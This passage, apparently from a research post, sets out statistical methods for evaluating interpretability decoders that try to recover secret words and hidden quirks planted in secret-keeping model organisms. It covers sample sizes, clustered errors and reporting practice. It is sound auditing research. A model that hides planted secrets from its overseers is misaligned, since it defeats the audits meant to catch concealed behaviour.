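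Newer secret-keeping organisms could help separate the effects of model family and size. The forty secret-word organisms built for *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* cover two families, Qwen and Gemma, both at 27 billion parameters. If the same words appear in both, researchers could compare scores word by word, so that differences in word difficulty don't affect the comparison. Each base model would still have its own oracle, so the comparison would show whether a result holds when both change, but not which of them caused a difference.

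## Working out how many organisms are needed

The number of organisms an evaluation needs depends on the claim it has to support. An evaluator can show that an oracle can read the hidden word out of one particular organism by testing that organism with many prompts, but showing that oracles recover 21% of hidden words requires a sample of everything that claim covers.

| Claim | What the evaluation has to sample |
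|---|---|
| Accuracy is 40% on this organism | Prompts |
| It is 40% for this word, recipe and base model | Training runs |
| It is 40% for any word planted with this recipe in this base model | Words, each with its own run |
| It is 40% for any word planted in this base model | Words and recipes |
| It is 40% for any word planted in a language model | Words, recipes and base models |

Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, draw the same distinction between an artifact, meaning one saved model, and the procedure that produced it. They trained BERT, an older Google language model, 25 times, each time with new starting weights and a new data order. Accuracy on a test of how models interpret pronouns stayed close to 63%, but a measure of gender bias on the same test ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 across seeds. Someone who studied only one of these models could have reported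 almost any value in that range as a property of BERT.

### The variance of an average score

Suppose an evaluation covers R recipes, trains S runs of each, and tests every run on P prompts. The variance of the overall average is

a/R + b/(RS) + c/(RSP)

where a is the variance between recipes, b the variance between runs of the same recipe, and c the variance between prompts within a run. The square root of the total is the standard error, and a 95% margin is roughly twice that on either side. If every run has a different word, b also includes the differences between words.

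Extra prompts reduce only the last term, which is usually small already. For example, if a is 0.09, b is 0.0025 and c is 0.16 (invented values), twelve recipes with one run each give a standard error of 9.5 points with 10 prompts per organism, 8.9 with 100 and 8.8 with 1,000.

The formula assumes that each run gets its own prompts, but all the organisms usually answer the same ones, so a set of easy prompts raises every score together. This adds a fourth term, d/P, where d is the variance in prompt difficulty that all the runs share. Training more organisms does not reduce this term. If d is 0.04 and there are 20 prompts, it alone contributes a standard error of 4.5 points.

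Sampling several answers to each prompt reduces part of c. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives an example where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Two answers per question cut the variance of the average by a third, four cut it by half, and no number can cut it by more than two thirds. For a question with a one-word answer, such as "Male" or "Female", reading the probability of the right word gives the full reduction without sampling. Setting the sampling temperature to zero is a bad substitute. Miller shows a similar case in which doing so rounds every probability to 0 or 1 and triples the variance between questions.

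### How much 2,000 answers are worth

The design effect, a standard formula from survey sampling, measures how much precision an evaluation loses because its answers come in groups. If each organism answers m prompts, and two answers from the same organism have a correlation of r, the variance of the average is larger than for independent answers by the factor

1 + (m − 1)r

If the decoder gives m answers on one organism, each with variance v, and any two have correlation r, the variance of their sum is mv(1 + (m − 1)r). The individual answers contribute mv, and each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs adds a covariance of rv. If the answers were independent, the total would be mv. For right-or-wrong scores, r is also the share of the total variance that lies between organisms. It is 0 if the decoder has the same true accuracy on every organism, and 1 if it always succeeds on some and always fails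 on the rest.

Suppose an oracle scores 21% on 20 organisms with 100 prompts each. If the 2,000 answers were independent, the margin would be 1.96 × √(0.21 × 0.79 / 2,000), or 1.8 points.

| Correlation r | Design effect | Equivalent independent answers | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2,000 | 2 points |
| 0.5 | 50.5 | 40 | 13 points |
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 18 points |

The true r for the Taboo organisms is unknown, because Karvonen and colleagues published the average of 21% without the scores of the individual organisms. In the earlier hypothetical, where the oracle always succeeds on four organisms, sometimes on one and never on fifteen, r is about 0.95.

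Correlations large enough to matter are common in ordinary benchmarks. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which estimate the effect of this correlation from the data by adding up the products of deviations within each group. On MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, clustering raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points, which by the formula above implies an r of about 0.28. On a reading test with many questions per passage, the clustered standard error was three times the naive one.

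Decoder evaluations should treat each organism as a cluster. In the invented table at the start, the average over four runs of one recipe was 48%. Treating the 4,000 answers as independent gives a margin of 1.5 points. Treating the four runs as the sample gives a standard error of 14 points. The margin is then 45 points, because the multiplier for so few runs is 3.18 instead of 1.96. Statistical software often applies 1.96 to clustered standard errors by default, which makes the interval much too narrow when there are only a few organisms.

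### More runs or more recipes

The second example compares two ways to use twenty training runs, with assumed standard deviations of 0.30 between recipes and 0.05 between runs. It ignores the small contribution from prompts.

| Design | Variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 recipe, 20 runs | 0.09 + 0.0025/20 | 0.30 |
| 10 recipes, 2 runs each | 0.09/10 + 0.0025/20 | 0.10 |
| 20 recipes, 1 run each | 0.09/20 + 0.0025/20 | 0.07 |

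Twenty runs of one recipe are hardly better than one run if the claim is about recipes in general. The value of 0.30 is invented but not extreme, since the logit lens scores of the five recipes for the submarine quirk on OLMo have a standard deviation of 26 points. The 0.05 is closer to a guess, because nobody has published a figure for the spread of decoding scores between runs.

For a fixed number of runs, one run per recipe always gives the most precise average. However, a new recipe takes effort to design and tune, so repeating an old one may be less work. If setting up a recipe takes as much effort as x training runs, then for the same total effort, a second run per recipe improves precision only if x is greater than 2a/b, which is 72 here. The better reason to repeat some recipes is that an evaluator can't estimate a and b separately without repeats.

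### The number of recipes for a given margin

The third illustration uses the same standard deviation of 0.30 between recipes to calculate how many recipes are needed for a useful margin. The evaluator has to estimate the standard deviation from the same few recipes, so the correct multiplier comes from the t distribution, which allows for the uncertainty in that estimate. The usual multiplier of 1.96 doesn't allow for it, and would give 9 recipes for a margin of 20 points and 35 for 10 points.

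| Recipes | Multiplier | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.30 | 75 points |
| 5 | 2.78 | 37 points |
| 7 | 2.45 | 28 points |
| 12 | 2.20 | 19 points |
| 37 | 2.03 | 10 points |

So a margin of 20 points requires about 12 recipes, and a margin of 10 points requires about 37. Because no published suite of organisms has close to 37 recipes, researchers can't yet support a claim such as "oracles find 40% of planted secrets, give or take 10 points" for recipes in general.

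These margins apply to the average, but an auditor with one suspect model needs to know how the decoder will do on that model. The margin for a single new recipe is

t · s · √(1 + 1/R)

where s is the standard deviation between recipes and t is the multiplier. With 12 recipes it is 69 points, and even with an unlimited number it would be 59. Training more organisms therefore can't make the decoder dependable on the next one. Only a decoder whose scores vary less between recipes would do that.

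### Why three seeds estimate a spread poorly

Three runs can show that a score is roughly repeatable, but they give only a vague idea of how much it varies. The table shows the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation when the measured one is 5 points, assuming scores are normally distributed.

| Runs | Interval for the true standard deviation |
|---|---|
| 3 | 2.6 to 31 points |
| 5 | 3.0 to 14 points |
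| 10 | 3.4 to 9.1 points |
| 25 | 3.9 to 7.0 points |

With three runs, there is a 22% chance that the measured standard deviation is less than half the true one, so three close scores from a single recipe are weak evidence of stability.

Pooling runs across recipes helps. Three runs of each of seven recipes, as in the baking experiment on OLMo, give an interval of 3.7 to 7.9 points if all the recipes vary equally. Ten recipes with two runs each do nearly as well. Spreading the repeats over many recipes is usually better than rerunning one recipe many times, though pooling can hide a single unstable recipe.

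### Comparing two decoders on the same organisms

Comparing two decoders takes far fewer organisms than estimating a rate, as long as both decoders read the same ones. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017) explain why for psychology experiments in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*. Applied to decoders, their explanation treats each score as the sum of five parts: an overall average, the decoder's general advantage, how readable the organism is, how well the decoder suits that organism, and noise. The organism's readability cancels out of the difference between the two scores only if both decoders read the same organism.

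Let σ be the standard deviation of each decoder's scores across organisms, and ρ the correlation between the two decoders' scores. The variance of the average difference over n shared organisms is

2σ²(1 − ρ)/n

With σ at 0.30 and ρ at 0.9, ten shared organisms give a margin of about 10 points on the difference. With separate organisms, the same margin requires about 70 for each decoder. If ρ is only 0.5, it requires 37 shared organisms. Decoders that work in similar ways, such as two oracles, probably have a higher ρ than an oracle and the logit lens.

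A margin describes the precision of a result, but an evaluator who is planning an experiment also wants a good chance of detecting a real difference. Miller gives a formula for this. If there are enough prompts for their noise to be negligible, it reduces to

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · ω² / δ²

where δ is the true difference, ω is the standard deviation of the differences, and the two numbers correspond to a 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detection. Take the oracle's lead of 59 to 52 on the side instruction. With the σ of 0.30 and ρ of 0.9 above, ω is 0.134 and n is 29, or about 31 after a correction for small samples. The published comparison has one organism.

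(The worked example in Miller contains an apparent slip. It gives ω² as 1/9 for two models whose scores have variance 1/12 and correlation 0.5, but the formula gives 1/12. The recommended number of questions then falls from 969 to 727.)

### When the decoder succeeds every time

When a decoder succeeds on every organism, the measured spread is zero, but the number of organisms still limits how low the true success rate could plausibly be. If the true rate is p, the chance of succeeding on all n organisms is pⁿ. Solving pⁿ = 0.05 for p gives the lowest true rate compatible with the result at one-sided 95% confidence.

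| Result | True success rate is above about |
|---|---|
| 2 of 2 organisms | 22% |
| 3 of 3 | 37% |
| 5 of 5 | 55% |
| 10 of 10 | 74% |
| 20 of 20 | 86% |
| 59 of 59 | 95% |

A decoder that succeeds on all five organisms tested could therefore still fail on four organisms in ten. The oracle read both user-gender organisms nearly perfectly, but two successes rule out only success rates below about 22%. Similarly, a decoder that finds nothing in five organisms could still succeed on up to 45% of others.

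The evaluator has to define success before the test, for example as naming the word on at least half of the prompts. The organisms also have to be drawn independently from the population the claim covers, since five runs with the word "gold" provide no evidence about other words.

A mixed result needs the full binomial calculation. For example, the region-based decoder found the word in 13 of 21 Taboo organisms, a measured rate of 62%, and the calculation puts its true rate above about 42%.

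### Recipes as fixed or random factors

Statisticians call a factor random if the levels in an experiment are a sample from a larger set that the conclusion should cover, and fixed if the conclusion concerns only the levels tested. In a memory experiment, the participants are normally random. Judd and colleagues point out that the words they memorize should often be random too, because the researcher wants a result that holds for other words. Researchers who average over the words, ignoring their variation, get far too many false positives. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, shows the size of this bias on well-known data sets.

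For decoders, treating the recipe as fixed or random can reverse the conclusion about whether a design is adequate. If the recipe is fixed, a drops out of the variance, and twenty runs of one recipe estimate the result for that recipe with a standard error of 0.05/√20, or about 1 point. If the recipe is random, the same runs estimate the result for recipes in general, with a standard error of 30 points.

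Recipes are hard to treat as a random factor because no complete list of them exists to sample from. Researchers choose the ones they know, which mostly need few resources and are known to work. Real models acquire unwanted behaviour in ways that may resemble none of these. The research-methods blog Data Colada makes a similar objection to the psychology literature, including the 2012 paper. It argues that papers on stimulus selection recommend dozens or hundreds of stimuli but pay little attention to how researchers should choose them, as if any sample were representative. For example, 37 variants of transcript distillation would satisfy the formula above but reveal little about DPO.

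It therefore seems best to treat the tested recipes as fixed in the main result and report a score for each one. The calculation that treats recipes as random still gives a rough lower limit on the uncertainty about an untested recipe. It also makes sense to choose recipes that differ from each other, and to include some that are likely to be hard to decode. Szablewski and colleagues recommend including students distilled from trained teachers for this reason, and organisms made with integrated DPO where the budget allows. Base models are nearly always fixed, since few studies can test more than two or three.

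Words are easier. An evaluator can draw them at random from a list of common nouns, and the result then applies to that list.

### The intervals in the Lottery study

Szablewski and colleagues report an uncertainty for each kind of decoder, but none of these covers the difference between training runs.

For oracles, the paper uses Wilson intervals, a standard method for proportions that treats every verdict as independent. It describes these intervals as nominal. Each organism has 120 investigator calls at the selected layer, and two judge prompts score each call. If all 240 verdicts were independent, an accuracy of 50% would have a margin of about 6 points. But the calls draw on four batches of context prompts, so 60 verdicts share each batch. With a correlation of 0.3 within a batch (an invented value), the design effect is 18.7 and the margin grows to about 27 points.

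The intervals for steering are better. The researchers generated 16 sets of text per organism, gave each set to five investigators, and had three graders score each guess. They then used a nested analysis of variance, which separates the variation between text sets, investigators and graders, so the fifteen scores for one set aren't treated as independent results. But all 16 sets use the same 20 prompts, so the intervals don't account for how results might vary with other prompts.

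For the logit lens, the uncertainty is the standard error over 35 token positions. The highest score for a submarine organism is 68.7% ± 6.0. Nearby positions in the same conversation are unlikely to be independent, so the standard error may be too small.

None of this overturns the large effects. For example, if distillation made no difference, there would be a 1/64 (1.6%) chance of students having lower average oracle accuracy for all three quirks on both base models. These six comparisons aren't entirely independent, since they share recipes and each base model has one oracle, but they draw on 75 students. A ten-point gap between two individual organisms doesn't have comparable support.

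An evaluator can get better intervals from data like these without training anything. The simplest way is to reduce each organism to one average and calculate the interval from the spread of those averages. The Multi-Bootstrap of Sellam and colleagues handles organisms and prompts together:

1. Draw organisms at random from the ones tested, with replacement, until there are as many as before. Some will appear twice and others not at all.
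2. Draw prompts in the same way, and use the same draw for every organism.
3. Calculate the average score, or the average difference between two decoders on the drawn organisms.
4. Repeat this a thousand times or more. The middle 95% of the results is the interval.

Their own results show that leaving out one source of variation can make a result look significant when it is not. In a comparison of two ways to reduce gender bias, drawing only new seeds gave a p-value of 0.005, drawing only new test items gave 0.053, and drawing both gave 0.132. The method needs a reasonable number of seeds. With three organisms, there are only ten different combinations to draw, and the interval will be too narrow.

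### What the published suites can support

| Suite | Organisms | Secrets or behaviours | Recipes | Base models | Runs per combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and colleagues, Taboo on Gemma | 20 | 20 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Taboo | 20 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, AuditBench | 56 | 14 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Szablewski and colleagues, directly trained | 61 | 3 | 7 | 2 | 1 (3 for baking on OLMo) |

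The best suite depends on the claim, and it isn't always the one with the most organisms. If an evaluator wants to know whether one recipe is harder to decode than another, including for behaviours that weren't tested, the sample size is the number of behaviours that both recipes share. If the gap between the recipes has a standard deviation of 30 points across behaviours, the margin of error on the average gap is about 17 points with the fourteen behaviours of AuditBench, 37 with five Taboo words and 75 with three quirks.

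On that assumption, the 29-point gap between the easiest and hardest AuditBench recipes would probably hold for other behaviours, at least for the whole audit, which is what the study measured. Three quirks are far too few to estimate an average ranking of recipes. The twenty Taboo organisms, each with a different word, are a reasonable sample of words but not of recipes.

### Minimum designs for two budgets

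With a small budget, about 18 organisms on one base model are enough for a rough rate and a good comparison of decoders. The evaluator can make twelve recipes by combining three training methods (for example transcript distillation, DPO and distillation from a teacher) with two data mixtures and two sources of text. Four secret words rotate among the recipes, so each training method has every word once. The other six organisms repeat six of the recipes with the same words and new seeds, to estimate the spread between runs.

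With the invented spreads used above, the twelve recipes give a margin of about 19 points on the average rate and 8 or 9 points on the difference between two decoders. The 19-point margin is too narrow, because recipes that share a training method aren't independent. If the method matters much more than the mixture or the text, the effective number of recipes is closer to three than to twelve. One hundred prompts per organism are plenty.

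On models with about a billion parameters, the 18 runs take about nine A100 hours, plus time for the teachers and the trial runs for matching. Larger secret-keeping organisms will take longer. Someone who can train only five organisms should claim only that the secret is or isn't decodable, or that one decoder beats another by a wide margin, and should make no claim about the rate.

A large budget could cover 72 organisms on two base models:

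- Twelve recipes that differ as much as possible, including integrated DPO and distilled students.
- Two words per recipe, from a pool of six, with the same assignment on both base models. This makes 48 organisms.
- A second run for one of the two words, for every recipe and base model. The 24 repeated pairs estimate the spread between runs about as well as 25 runs of one recipe would.
- At least two oracles per base model, trained with different seeds and each tested on all the organisms for that base model.

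If both base models have about a billion parameters, the six integrated runs take about 96 H100 hours in total, and the other 66 runs take about 33 A100 hours. Szablewski and colleagues used an estimated 192 H100 hours and 62 A100 hours for their whole project, so a small research group could do these runs. Testing two base models can reveal that a result doesn't carry over from one to the other, but it isn't enough to establish that a result holds for base models in general.

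### What to report

- The claim, and which factors it treats as fixed and which as random.
- The number of secrets, recipes, base models, runs, oracles and prompts, listed separately. "2,000 trials" is not a sample size.
- A table with one row per organism that gives its word or quirk, recipe, base model, seed and decoding score. An average can't replace this.
- The behavioural measurements and the noise floor for each organism, next to its score.
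- The standard deviation between runs and between recipes, with the number of runs and recipes behind each.
- What each error bar covers. A sentence such as "95% interval over 12 organisms, t distribution" is enough.
- For a comparison of decoders, the difference on each organism and the correlation between the two sets of scores.
- How the evaluator chose the recipes and words, and whether anyone had tried the decoder on them before.
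- All failed and excluded runs, with the reasons.
- The frozen decoder settings, and any that changed after scoring began.
- The score for every prompt and organism in a downloadable file, so that others can run the paired and clustered analyses themselves.
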